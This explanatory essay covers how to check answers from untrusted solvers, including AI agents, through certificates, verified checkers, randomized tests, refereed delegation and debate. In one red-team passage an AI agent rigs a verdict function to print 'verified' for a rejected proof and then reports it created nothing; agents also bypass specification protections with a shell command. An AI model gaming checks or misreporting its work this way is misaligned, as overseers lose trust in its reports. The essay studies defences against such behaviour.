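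People can also fix a problem statement before they credit a solution. Problem 728 was ambiguous, and the AI result answers a stronger version that people took to be the intended question, according to *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026).

The best figures on how often this happens come from Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. In December 2025 they ran an AI agent called Aletheia on the 700 Erdős problems then listed as open. Aletheia wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and its built-in verifier passed 212 of them as potentially correct. Mathematicians could definitely mark 200 of these right or wrong:

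| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but not for the problem Erdős intended | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |

A perfect proof checker that used Aletheia's reading of each problem would reject the 137 flawed answers and accept the other 63, but 50 of those 63 would still not solve the intended problem. Checking the logic would raise the share of useful answers from 6.5% of all 200 to about 21% of those accepted, and any further improvement has to come from better questions.

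Some of that improvement should be easy. The most common cause was that Aletheia chose the wrong meaning for a technical term that has several legitimate ones, because nobody had given it the conventions listed on Bloom's website. Problem 75 was more troublesome. Aletheia correctly solved a non-trivial problem, and the website had copied the wording accurately from one of Erdős's papers. The team learned that Erdős's own formulation was flawed only after consulting outside experts.

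### Why misstated questions get answered first

Most of the problems on the list are presumably sound, but so many correct answers were to misread questions because solvers are more likely to succeed when a mistake has made a problem easy. This selection pressure exists even if the solver has no bad intent. Suppose a market posts 1,000 faithful statements of hard problems and 50 statements that a mistake has made trivial. A solver that can prove 1% of the hard ones and 80% of the trivial ones will submit 10 proofs of real results and 40 of trivial ones. Faulty statements then account for 80% of the accepted proofs, although they make up fewer than 5% of the statements posted.

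The maintainers of the Formal Conjectures collection seem to see this effect. When they inspect the statements that automated provers have proved or disproved, they mostly find misstatements, and they have fixed 291 so far.

The choice of questions matters, though. In another project, an AI system resolved 44 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, and human reviewers found no misstatement in any of them. A question about a sequence of whole numbers is often close to code already, which probably helps. But the reviewers looked only at the resolved conjectures, and *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark built on the larger set they came from, warns that at least some of that set are probably misstated.

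### When several answers pass

Suppose the city has closed every gap it can think of in its requirements, and two plans still pass, one with stations at A, C and E and the other with stations at B, D and F. Someone who owns the land at A will submit the first plan, and someone who owns the land at D will submit the second. Either plan does what the city asked for, but the city has let a landowner decide where the stations go.

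If M answers pass, the solver makes log₂ M yes-or-no decisions in picking one of them. That is one decision on the ring, where two answers pass, and about 20 on a larger map with a million equally good plans.

This freedom matters only if the passing answers differ in a way the city cares about. If the city can describe the difference, it should add it to the specification, for example by ranking valid plans by land price. That leaves the differences nobody thought to mention. For example, many different programs can pass every test, and some of them may contain a back door.

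One remedy, in principle, is to accept only the *canonical* answer, the one that a fixed rule picks from all those that pass. A common rule takes the shortest answer and breaks ties alphabetically. On the ring this gives A, C, E, whoever submits it. Christiano used this rule in a 2010 thought experiment, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, which asks hostile genies a series of yes-or-no questions to extract the shortest and alphabetically first proof of a theorem. Christiano later added a note that the scheme "doesn't work at all", pointing to commenters, one of whom had argued that the genies could coordinate. Another commenter described the danger that the rule addresses, a correct answer with "all of its degrees of freedom besides correctness optimized against you".

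Even without genies, it is hard to check that an answer is canonical, because the checker has to rule out every shorter or earlier plan. A solver with no competition can withhold the canonical answer and submit the one it prefers. In an open market, a rival can replace B, D, F by submitting A, C, E, and nobody has to judge which plan is better. This protection works only if some rival can find the earlier answer and has a reason to look for it.

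A canonical rule can also make a bad specification worse, because the shortest answer that passes is often one that uses a loophole. If the software counts unmeasured trips as zero minutes, the shortest passing plan may be a single station at an unsurveyed site. An alphabetical rule also favours whoever owns site A, so the city should assign the letters by lot.

Using less of the answer is sometimes simpler. A buyer who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can have the checker report "accepted" and never read the proof, so it doesn't matter what else the solver wrote in it.

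### Before submissions open

Most of these failures are easier to prevent before the first answer arrives.

1. Have someone other than the solver write the specification. When Boris Alexeev, who had run Aristotle on problem 124, used it to produce a Lean proof for problem 367, Alexeev wrote the final statement by hand to guard against exploits, according to an account quoted in Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*. An AI system can write the first draft if a person who understands the purpose reviews it. For FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark of 68 open conjectures, Adamczewski and Bloom had software draft 18 of the Lean statements, and Bloom checked each one against the original problem. Like the better.codes checker, theirs accepts only a proof of the fixed statement. It also requires identical definitions, because a solver could otherwise redefine a term and make the claim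 trivially true.

2. Test the specification on answers known to be bad. The city could submit a plan that fails at rush hour, a plan with no stations and a plan that relies on an unmeasured trip. It should also submit a few good plans, to catch a rule that rejects too much. The Formal Conjectures collection contains 2,144 small test statements for this purpose, and its maintainers run an automated prover on new entries to catch misstatements before they accept them. Software can find some mistakes without any knowledge of what the author wanted. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on about 10,000 Lean problems, many of them versions of one another, and confirmed 398 defects by machine. Some were statements with contradictory conditions, which make any conclusion provable. Others had concrete counterexamples. A person still has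 to judge whether a consistent statement is the right one.

3. Fix the specification before submissions open, so that nobody can fit it to an answer. When an AI-found counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem about polynomials, appeared in July 2026, the Formal Conjectures collection already contained a statement of the conjecture, and a formal proof against that statement confirmed the result. Fixed rules will still contain mistakes, as anyone who has argued over the wording of a bet knows. The fairest way to handle one is probably to honour the published text for answers already submitted and to open a new round with a corrected version.

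4. List what the specification leaves out. For OpenAI's manuscripts, one line per paper naming the theorem that the code proves would have been enough. For the ambulance stations, the list might include flooding, staffing, land prices and what happens when two calls come in at once. Someone at the city then has to look at the accepted plan with that list in hand before anyone pours concrete.

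## Checking answers that come with a proof

Once the city has settled its rules, it can confirm with six look-ups that stations at A, C and E reach every district. The city also wants to know that it isn't building one station too many, so it has to rule out every plan with two stations. Simple counting was enough to do this on the ring, but it helps less on an irregular map, where one site may reach five districts and another only one.

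A solver can submit a better argument by listing districts 1, 3 and 5. Only sites A and F reach district 1, only B and C reach district 3, and only D and E reach district 5. No site appears twice, so no station can serve two of these districts, and the city needs at least three stations. The checker can confirm this from the table, and the same argument works on any map where a solver finds such a list.

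### Giving each district a weight

Suppose instead that there are five districts in a ring and five sites, each reaching two neighbouring districts. Two stations reach at most four districts, so the city still needs three. But a list can now prove only that it needs at least two, because any three of the five districts include a pair of neighbours, and one site reaches both.

A solver can get around this by giving each district a weight so that no site reaches districts with a total weight above 1. On this map, every district can have weight one half. Each station then reaches a weight of 1, while the five districts together weigh 2.5. Two stations reach a total weight of at most 2, so the city needs at least three.

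The argument works for any weights that follow the rule. If k stations reach every district, then

total weight of all districts ≤ sum of the weights that the k stations reach ≤ k.

The first step holds because the sum counts every district at least once, and the second holds because the districts that any one station reaches have a total weight of at most 1. The earlier list is the special case in which districts 1, 3 and 5 have weight 1 and the others have weight 0.

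Finding the weights with the largest total is a *linear program*, a problem of maximising or minimising a sum under limits that are also sums. Every linear program has a *dual*. Here the dual is to find the fewest stations that would be enough if the city could build fractions of a station, as long as the fractions within reach of each district add up to at least 1. On the ring of five, half a station at each site is enough, for a total of 2.5. By the duality theorem, the two problems always have the same best value. So the largest number of stations that weights can prove necessary is the smallest number that would be enough if fractions were allowed.

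Standard software finds the weights, and the checker only has to compute one sum per site. The method also works for costs. If the weight within reach of each site is at most that site's price, the total weight is a lower limit on the cost of any valid plan. For example, if a city's plan costs $30 million and the weights total $28 million, no other valid plan would save more than $2 million, and the city may decide that this is close enough.

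### Maps on which the weights fall short

Now suppose there are four sites and six districts, one for each pair of sites, and each district can be reached only from its two sites. A plan with two stations leaves two sites empty, and no station reaches the district those two share, so the city needs three stations. But two stations' worth of coverage, split into half a station at each site, would serve every district, so no weights can prove that the city needs more than two.

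Here a short argument in words fills the gap, but nobody knows a form of short certificate that works on every map. Computer scientists put the problem in terms of *co-NP*, the class of yes-or-no questions whose no-answers all have short certificates. If the general ambulance question, one of the hardest in NP, were also in co-NP, the two classes would be equal, which most researchers doubt. So a solver may have found the best plan, and even know that it is the best, without having a short proof to submit. (A checker can sometimes manage without one by questioning the solver.)

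### Certifying algorithms

A *certifying algorithm* produces a certificate with every answer. Ross McConnell and co-authors set out a general theory of these algorithms in 2011, which *GraphTrials* (2024) summarises. The algorithm takes an input x and returns an answer y and a certificate w, and a checker W reads all three. W must accept only if y is a right answer for x, and the algorithm must always supply a w that W accepts. These two conditions make both of the checker's error rates zero, provided the solver runs the algorithm honestly.

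Checking must also be easy, preferably taking time proportional to the combined length of x, y and w, according to *A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification* (2021). It must be simple, too, to prove that a valid certificate implies a right answer, so someone who can't follow the algorithm can still see why its answer is right.

*A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) gives the example of the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others. Suppose a solver reports that it is 18 for 252 and 198. Dividing shows that 18 goes into both, but not that nothing larger does. For that, the solver adds the numbers 4 and −5, because

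4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18.

Because 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18, any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides 18, so it can't be larger than 18. The extended Euclidean algorithm finds the multipliers 4 and −5 while computing the greatest common divisor, so producing this certificate takes almost no extra computation.

McConnell and co-authors suggested that *every* algorithm should be certifying. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) recounts how the developers of one library of graph algorithms adopted the idea of certifying algorithms around 1995 and rewrote all their algorithms to supply certificates. One of these algorithms pairs up as many compatible items as possible. To show that no more pairs are possible, its certificate uses the fact that a group of five contains at most two separate pairs, which is similar to the rounding used for the ring of five.

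*A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* proposes proving that the checking programs themselves are correct. The library's developers had argued that their checkers were so simple that anyone could see they were correct, but recent tests of widely used checkers support the more cautious view.

### A refutation in two steps

Many impossibility claims can be written as the claim that a set of clauses can't all be satisfied together. A *clause* is a list of options, at least one of which must hold, and a SAT solver is a program that looks for a way to satisfy every clause in a set. Anybody can check a solution it finds, but if it reports that there is none, a wrong report looks the same as a right one unless the solver also supplies a proof.

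*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) gives a small example with two statements, x and y, and four clauses that cannot all hold, whether x and y are true or false. The solver's proof adds lines 5 and 6.

| Line | Clause | Hint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x or y | given |
| 2 | x or not y | given |
| 3 | not x or y | given |
| 4 | not x or not y | given |
| 5 | x | 1, 2 |
| 6 | no options left | 5, 3, 4 |

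To check line 5, suppose that x is false. Then y must be true by line 1, which breaks line 2, so x must be true. For line 6, since x is true, y must be true by line 3, which breaks line 4. The four clauses therefore cannot all be true.

The hints list which earlier lines to use and in what order, so the checker never has to search. The checker can therefore be a program short enough for someone to prove that it works.

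This format also covers the four-site map on which the weights fell short. Six clauses say that each district needs a station at one of its two sites. Another four say that at least one site in every group of three stays empty, which limits the city to two stations. The refutation takes three steps:

1. There must be a station at A. Without one, the districts that A shares with B, C and D would need stations at all three of those sites.
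2. There must be a station at B, because without one, the districts that it shares with C and D would need stations at both, and A makes three.
3. With stations at A and B, the limit leaves none for the district that C and D share.

A refutation like this exists for every impossible set of clauses, because in the worst case the solver can go through every combination. But the refutation may be enormous. The longest proofs Philipp tested were 4.6 gigabytes.

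### Building checkers with untrusted agents

Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, wanted software verification not to depend on solvers being correct. For example, Verus, a tool for proving that programs written in the language Rust meet their specifications, turns a program into many small questions of the form "is there a counterexample?" and sends them to a solver called z3. If z3 answers no every time, Verus declares the program correct, so a bug in z3 can make a faulty program pass.

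In Philipp's arrangement, AI agents write all the code, specifications and proofs, and nobody trusts the agents either. For each kind of certificate, agents first write a specification and a proof in Isabelle, a proof assistant with a small core that checks every step. Isabelle then generates a slow but dependable *reference checker*. Other agents write a fast checker in Rust and verify it with Verus. A person checks that each specification matches what was intended, but nobody reads the code or the proofs. After this review, the software environment is supposed to block the agents from changing the specifications. Another agent rebuilds everything and repeats the tests, because an agent's report on its own work doesn't count as evidence.

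The checkers certified all 3,726 of the z3 answers that Verus relied on for 20 Rust packages. This took about 22 minutes on a laptop, roughly as long as Verus had needed. But 3,533 of these answers (95%) came from verifying the three fast checkers themselves, and the rest came from examples that Philipp or the agents had written. Philipp notes that this result shows the format covers the code it was built for, but doesn't predict how well it would work on other people's code.

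Every certificate that the system accepts must also pass a checker that Isabelle generated, which doesn't depend on Verus or z3. The system therefore doesn't rely solely on a checker that certifies the proof of its own correctness, which may seem circular.

The other large test used answer-set programming, a way of stating planning problems as rules and quantities to minimize. Its solvers can report that no solution exists or that a given solution is the best possible. To show that a solution is the best possible, the certificate combines it with a proof that no other solution is better, just as the city needs both a plan with three stations and a proof that two aren't enough. Both checkers accepted the proofs from 15,662 of 15,693 runs, and the other 31 runs produced no valid proof. In 6,832 of the runs, the solver claimed only to have found a solution, which is easy to check.

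### Faulty solvers and faulty checkers

Philipp found errors in five solvers, including z3, which reported that no set of numbers could satisfy a condition that {0, 1, 2, 3} satisfies. Another solver, clasp, reported a solution as optimal when a better one existed. Without a certificate, a user would have had no way to notice these errors.

Three checkers also accepted false proofs. One, lrat-check, accepted "no options left" without any hints, so a single line could "refute" conditions that are easy to satisfy. Another, drat-trim, treats a number with a leading zero as base eight, so it reads "not 010" as "not 8" instead of "not 10" and wrongly finds a contradiction with "8".

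In 2025 the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* that it does little harm if language models hallucinate when writing proofs, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof. He was describing a small checker that is itself verified, and none of the three faulty checkers was verified. Philipp's verified checkers rejected all the false proofs that the others accepted. The argument therefore seems right, but it applies to fewer of the checkers in use than one might assume.

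A solver called Sundance produced valid proofs of the wrong problem, which verification didn't catch. In one test, the input assumed that x is 1, withdrew that assumption and then assumed that x is 2. Sundance ignored the withdrawal and proved that x can't be both. One of Philipp's verified checkers accepted this proof. To prevent this, the checker has to read the problem from the original source. The city should likewise check every certificate against its own table of travel times, not a copy from the solver.

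### The trusted base

The *trusted base* is everything that must work correctly for an acceptance to mean what it says. For the list of districts 1, 3 and 5, it consists of the travel table and whoever looks things up in it. Philipp's is much larger:

- the core of Isabelle and the part that generates programs
- the compilers, which turn the checkers' source code into machine instructions
- the part of Verus that reads Rust, which has three known bugs that let false claims through
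- the parsers, which read the questions
- the code that prints the verdict
- the tools that protect the specifications
- the specifications themselves

The specifications come to about 5,100 lines, including the versions rewritten for Verus, while the agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust. That is a large saving for human reviewers. For the simplest format, the one in the table above, the Isabelle specification is only 26 lines long. (Whether a specification asks for the right thing remains a separate question.)

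Nobody read the parsers, though. To check the agents' tests for one of them, a reviewer planted 18 errors in it, and the tests missed 15. Three of those 15 could have led the checker to accept false claims, for example by making the parser read "greater than" as "greater than or equal to". After the agents added 101 tests, the tests caught all 18 errors.

Philipp also attacked the system. The checker rejected all five false certificates, but the surrounding process had six holes. For instance, agents couldn't change a protected specification with the editing tools but could with an ordinary shell command. An AI agent that Philipp had told to attack the system altered the function that prints the verdict so that, under a particular setting, it printed "verified" for a rejected proof. The agent then reported that it had created nothing. Philipp closed the holes, but the protections still run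 under the same user account as the agents, so an agent that set out to disable them might succeed.

These specifications only require that accepted proofs be correct, so a checker that secretly rejects some valid proofs would still satisfy them. For Philipp's purposes, such a rejection only reduces coverage. In a solver market, it could deny an honest solver the prize, and whoever built the checker could use this to favour a friend. A market therefore also needs a guarantee that the checker accepts valid proofs, or at least a public set of valid proofs that anyone can use to test it.

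### Checking a calculation with coin flips

A checker that can make random choices can check some answers without a certificate. Suppose the city's traffic model requires multiplying two matrices, or tables of numbers, A and B, each with n rows and n columns. The schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications. A solver submits a matrix C and claims it is the product.

In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick test. The checker tosses a coin n times to make a column r of zeros and ones. It multiplies B by r, multiplies the result by A, and compares that with C times r. Each of the three products takes only n² multiplications. If C is right, the two results always match.

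To see why a wrong C rarely passes, let D be the difference between the true product and C. A wrong C means that D has a nonzero entry d in some row. When the checker multiplies that row by r, the result is

d × (one coin) + (a sum that depends on the other coins).

Whatever the other coins show, heads and tails on this one give different totals, and at most one of those totals is zero. So the test misses the error with probability at most one half.

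For example, take

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 51],

with a semicolon between rows. The last entry of C should be 50. With coins (1, 0), both sides give (19, 43) and the error slips through. With coins (1, 1), the true product gives (41, 93) and C gives (41, 94), so the checker rejects it. Here the error escapes whenever the second coin is 0, exactly half the time.

Twenty independent tests miss a wrong product with probability at most 1 in 2²⁰, which is less than one in a million. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, the twenty tests take 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for computing the product by the schoolbook method.

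This bound holds for every wrong answer, including one designed to pass, unlike the 11% rate of the checker that skipped district 6. But the checker needs to toss the coins after it receives the answer, because a solver who knew the results in advance could place an error where the tests would miss it. The checker also needs more tests if solvers can try repeatedly without penalty. If they submit a million wrong tables, the chance that at least one passes 20 tests can be as high as 61%. With 40 tests, it falls below one in a million.

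### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Certificates of impossibility are especially useful in software security, where the buyer wants to know that *no* input will make a program misbehave. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest attempt so far, in which Anthropic worked with the company Theorem and had its model Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

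The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many semi-random inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing can find bugs but can't show that there are none, since even a 100-byte input has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe. According to EconoTimes in *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the project turned each test into a mathematical claim that the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check, on any input under 64 megabytes. The work took a few weeks, with Claude writing the proofs and the core of the proof assistant Rocq checking them.

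*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) puts the total length of the proofs at about 180 million lines. OpenNET's Russian-language report, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), gives a length of about 600,000 lines for the proof of one program with 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. It also reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed.

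The guarantee covers only the 239 entry points where the fuzz tests call the 123 libraries, and it doesn't rule out bugs elsewhere in them. It assumes a mathematical model in which a program runs in a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, on Linux and a RISC-V processor.

The choice of processor matters because the proofs are about *compiled* programs. Compiling the same library for an x86 processor, a far more common type, produces different instructions that the RISC-V proof doesn't cover. The advantage of proofs about compiled programs, as Leip (2026) explains for a similar project in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, is that they don't require trusting the compiler. A proof about source code holds for the running program only if the compiler translated it correctly. Leip's project works on x86 directly and has published a proof for a complete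 program running on Linux.

Not crashing is also a modest requirement. A library that did nothing would meet it, so the proof alone can't show that a patch Claude made to remove a crash left the library's features intact. Ordinary tests still matter for checking that. OpenNET reports that in one case Claude went further and proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib follows the published standard.

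### Choosing a certificate and a checker

Some certificates take far more work to produce than others. A certificate for a greatest common divisor takes negligible work. Recording proofs made Philipp's answer-set solver take about 16% longer. Anthropic reported that Claude took 11 days to produce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems along the way. The solver does this work, but the buyer will pay for it through a larger prize.

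So it makes sense to ask for the cheapest certificate that settles the decision. The city could request a plan and weights, and pay for a full refutation only if the gap between the two is worth more than the refutation would cost. It also doesn't need proof of where an answer came from, because every answer in a solver market has to pass the same check. Such proof is useful to a customer who has paid for a particular model. Anthropic's FlashProve lets customers verify which model answered a prompt, at an overhead of 70 to 95 times, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

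Simple certificates are also preferable because checking them relies on fewer components that the city must trust. Checking weights requires only the travel table and some addition. Checking a refutation also requires a correct translation of the map into clauses, a parser and a checking program, and a fault in any of these could lead the city to accept a false claim. When a refutation is the only option, the city should translate the map itself or have someone it trusts do it.

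A second checker is valuable if a different team builds it with different tools. Philipp ran two checkers for the clause format on 14,555 test cases. They gave the same verdict every time, but the testing still revealed six differences in how they read their input. If each of two checkers independently let through one bad certificate in a thousand, only one in a million would get past both. If both must accept, though, a fault in either can block a correct answer, so it is better to send disagreements to a person than to reject them automatically.

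The one-in-a-million figure assumes that the checkers fail independently, but Philipp's checkers are only partly independent. Models from the same family wrote both, and one of the fast checkers has a parser modelled on the other's. The risk is smaller for proofs because different tools verified the two checkers, but both could still misread something in the same way. Similarly, two ambulance checkers built by rival firms would both approve a bad plan if the city gave them the same out-of-date travel table.

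## Checking by questioning solvers and letting them challenge each other

On a map with 100 sites, the only known proof that 20 stations are too few could be far too long to submit. A solver may still be able to convince the city by answering questions. In an *interactive proof*, a checker with little computing power asks a solver with much more a series of questions, some chosen at random. A solver that answers honestly will convince the checker of a true claim, but the checker will almost certainly reject a false one, whatever the solver answers.

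### Questioning one solver

The *sum-check protocol*, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised around 1990, checks the total of a sum that is too long for the checker to add up. The city can turn the ambulance question into such a sum by asking how many plans are valid. The claim that 20 stations are too few then means that the number of valid plans with at most 20 stations is zero.

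Take a tiny map with three sites and two districts. Ambulances from A and B reach district 1, and ambulances from B and C reach district 2. Let a, b and c each be 1 if the city builds at that site and 0 if it doesn't. The expression a + b − ab equals 1 if there is a station at A or B, and 0 otherwise, so

g(a, b, c) = (a + b − ab)(b + c − bc)

equals 1 for a plan that reaches both districts and 0 for any other plan. Adding up g over all eight plans gives the number of valid plans, which is 5. (Four of them include B, and the fifth has A and C.)

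Suppose a solver falsely claims that the total is 6. The first round has three steps:

1. The checker asks for a formula in b alone, which the solver gets by adding up g over the four choices of a and c. The right formula is (1 + b)², or 1 + 2b + b².
2. The checker adds the formula's values at b = 0 and b = 1, which should give the claimed total. The right formula gives 1 + 4 = 5, so the solver has to send a wrong one, such as 2 + b + b², which gives 2 + 4 = 6.
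3. The checker picks a random whole number from 1 to 1,000 and puts it in place of b. If it picks 10, the solver's formula gives 112 and the right one gives 121. The solver now has to defend the false claim that g(a, 10, c) adds up to 112 over the four choices of a and c.

Ten stations at B makes no sense as a real plan, but the algebra still works. Two different formulas with no power above b² agree at no more than two values of b, so a wrong formula passes this round with probability at most 2 in 1,000. Two more rounds replace c and a with random numbers in the same way, and then the checker computes g directly for the three numbers. A false total passes all three rounds with probability at most 4 in 1,000, and the checker can make this probability as small as it likes by choosing random numbers from a wider range.

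Eight plans are easy to count without a protocol, but 30 sites give about a billion plans, and the checker still needs only 30 rounds. The count can be limited to the plans the city wants to rule out by multiplying g by a factor that is 1 for plans within the permitted number of stations and 0 for larger ones.

Adi Shamir soon extended the method to every question in *PSPACE*, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who wins a game of Go with a limit on turns. Interactive proofs with a polynomial-time checker can't settle any question outside PSPACE, so the class of questions they can settle, called IP, is equal to PSPACE.

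An honest solver might have to add up more terms than any computer could just to write down the first formula for 100 sites. In 2008, Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum designed a version for delegating computations that a solver can finish. It applies sum-check to one layer of the computation at a time, so the honest solver's work stays polynomial. If there are few layers, meaning that many of the steps could run in parallel, the checker needs little more time than it takes to read the input. This helps a city that wants to outsource a large calculation, but it doesn't make counting the plans for 100 sites feasible.

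A different limit matters more for decisions that involve judgement. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that IP = PSPACE fails when the computation may consult a black box, such as a person's opinion. In sum-check, for example, the checker has to evaluate g at b = 10, but nobody can ask a juror for an opinion on a plan that includes station B ten times. Efficient checking becomes possible again if two solvers compete.

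### Two solvers and a referee

Suppose the city's travel times come from a traffic simulation of 2³⁰ (about a billion) steps, and two solvers report different results. The referee can't run the whole simulation but can run any single step. Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum showed how to settle such a dispute with a method called *refereed delegation*.

Both solvers agree on the starting state and disagree on the final one. The referee asks each for the state at the midpoint, after 536,870,912 steps. If their answers match, the dispute lies in the second half; otherwise, it lies in the first. The referee then asks about the midpoint of that half. After 30 halvings, one step remains, and the solvers agree on the state before it but not the state after it. The referee runs this step and sees who is wrong. An honest solver always wins, because it has accepted only true states.

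The state of a simulation may fill a large memory, so the solvers instead send a *hash*, a short code that in practice differs whenever the data differ. As *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) explains, the referee asks only for the parts of memory that the disputed step reads or writes, and for enough hashes to check those parts against the hashes sent earlier. Doubling the length of the simulation adds one question. *Refereed Learning* (2025) describes such protocols as simpler and much more efficient than those for a single untrusted solver.

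In exchange, the city has to assume that at least one solver is honest and able to run the computation. *Verde* (2025), which adapts the method to machine-learning programs, describes what happens when this assumption fails. If all the solvers are dishonest and they disagree, the referee exposes all but one and accepts the wrong answer of the last. If they all give the same wrong answer, there is no dispute, so the referee accepts it without checking. The solvers also need to compute in exactly the same way, because two honest solvers whose chips round numbers differently would otherwise end up in a dispute.

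Kong, Peikert and colleagues (2019), in *Outsourcing Computation*, replaced the honest solver with two selfish ones. In their *minimal refereed mechanism*, both solvers commit to an answer and to a hash of the whole computation. If they agree, each receives the cost of the work plus a bonus. If they disagree, the referee searches for the first difference between their computations, then pays the winner a much larger sum and the loser nothing.

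Suppose running the simulation costs $100, answering the referee costs $1 and the bonus is $20. The formula then pays each solver $120 if they agree, and pays the winner of a dispute 2 × $101 + 2 × $20 = $242. The two solvers could agree to skip the work and submit the same invented result, for a profit of $120 each. But either could betray the other by running the simulation and winning the dispute, for a profit of $242 − $101 = $141. If both do the work, each makes a profit of $20, and a solver that switched to a false answer would be paid nothing.

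Kong and colleagues proved that, with suitable payments, both solvers compute honestly in every equilibrium. The referee then only has to compare two answers. The hash matters because a lazy solver could guess the answer to a yes-or-no question half the time, but it can't guess the hash of a billion steps. The proof holds even if the solvers talk to each other, but not if they can make binding deals. In the example, a contract with a $30 penalty for betrayal would be enough to protect the fraud, and so would a common owner.

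Christiano considered a more mixed group in Arbital's *Delegating to a mixed crowd*, an early and openly rough sketch. Suppose you have ten programs as capable as people, and you suspect that one or two are helpful while the rest may be malicious. Each program gets a budget of points. Any program may propose an action and claim that you would approve of it, and any other may challenge that claim. You then arbitrate the argument, and if the challenger wins, it takes points from the proposer.

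Christiano didn't know whether this would work, but guessed that it would if and only if the arguments worked. The arguments could be frequent, very complicated and between very intelligent parties, and the arbitrator would have almost no time to consider them. Christiano also expected collusion to be a serious concern if every program acted only to earn points.

### Arguments in ordinary language

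In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems, usually called Alice and Bob, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system said the most true and useful things, and training rewards each system for winning. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the paper treats as something to test in each setting.

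Suppose Alice says that her plan still reaches every district in time whichever five roads flood. In a city with 500 roads there are about 255 billion sets of five, so the judge can't try them all. But if the plan has a weakness, Bob only has to name one set of five roads that cuts off a district, and the judge can look at the map. Two turns are therefore enough to settle a question of the form

there is a plan x such that, for every set of closures y, R(x, y) holds,

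where R is a check that the judge can do alone. If Alice could reply to Bob, for instance by sending ambulances another way, the question would gain another "there is". Irving and colleagues showed that perfect play with polynomially many turns can settle any question in PSPACE with a polynomial-time judge. They offered this as an analogy, since real debaters don't play perfectly and people aren't algorithms.

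The debate stays short because it follows a single line of argument. Bob picks the weakest part of Alice's case, Alice defends that part, and the judge never hears the rest. Refereed delegation works the same way when it halves a simulation. The judge also needs some evidence that the debaters can't fake. In the paper's one experiment, the debaters chose which pixels of a handwritten digit to reveal but could not alter them. The judge was an image classifier, and with six pixels its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

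### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob can attack the weakest part only if he can find it. Suppose Alice claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a fast test that the number isn't prime, but they don't know its factors. Alice splits the possible factors, from 2 up to the number's square root, into ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false but has no feasible way to tell which. Whichever range Bob attacks, Alice splits it again, and the debate probably ends at a number that really isn't a factor, so Alice wins even though her original claim is false.

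Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after it had come up unintentionally in experiments. It doesn't arise in refereed delegation, because an honest solver has run the whole computation and can recognise every false state.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed *doubly-efficient debate*, which avoids this problem. Alice must write out her entire argument in steps small enough for a person to judge, Bob points to a faulty step, and the person judges only a fixed number of steps, however long the argument is. The honest side can always win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Alice's trick with the ranges fails because she could never finish writing out the divisions. But the method works only if a complete argument exists and the honest debater can produce it. For a contract, that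 means justifying every clause in advance, including those that nobody would have questioned.

*Prover-estimator debate* is designed to keep the short exchanges. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) proposed a version in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* in which Alice divides her claim into parts and Bob only has to estimate how probable each part is. Alice then picks a part and bets that Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen part until they reach a question that a person can judge.

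Say that Alice has four ranges, exactly one of which contains a factor. Bob gives each a 75% chance of containing none. If Alice picks one at random and bets that 75% is too low, she gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 once, so on average she makes

¾ × 0.25 − ¼ × 0.75 = 0.

Bob doesn't need to find the flaw, because Alice can't profit from it without finding it either.

This makes it harder for an honest Alice to defend a sound argument, since Bob can express doubt about every part of it. The guarantee therefore requires a *stable* argument, meaning that if each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some small number ρ. The paper gives the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to fail before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. An argument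 with 1,000 steps that must all be right has a ρ of 1,000. The protocol rejects a true claim if Alice has no stable argument for it, but instability does not let false claims through.

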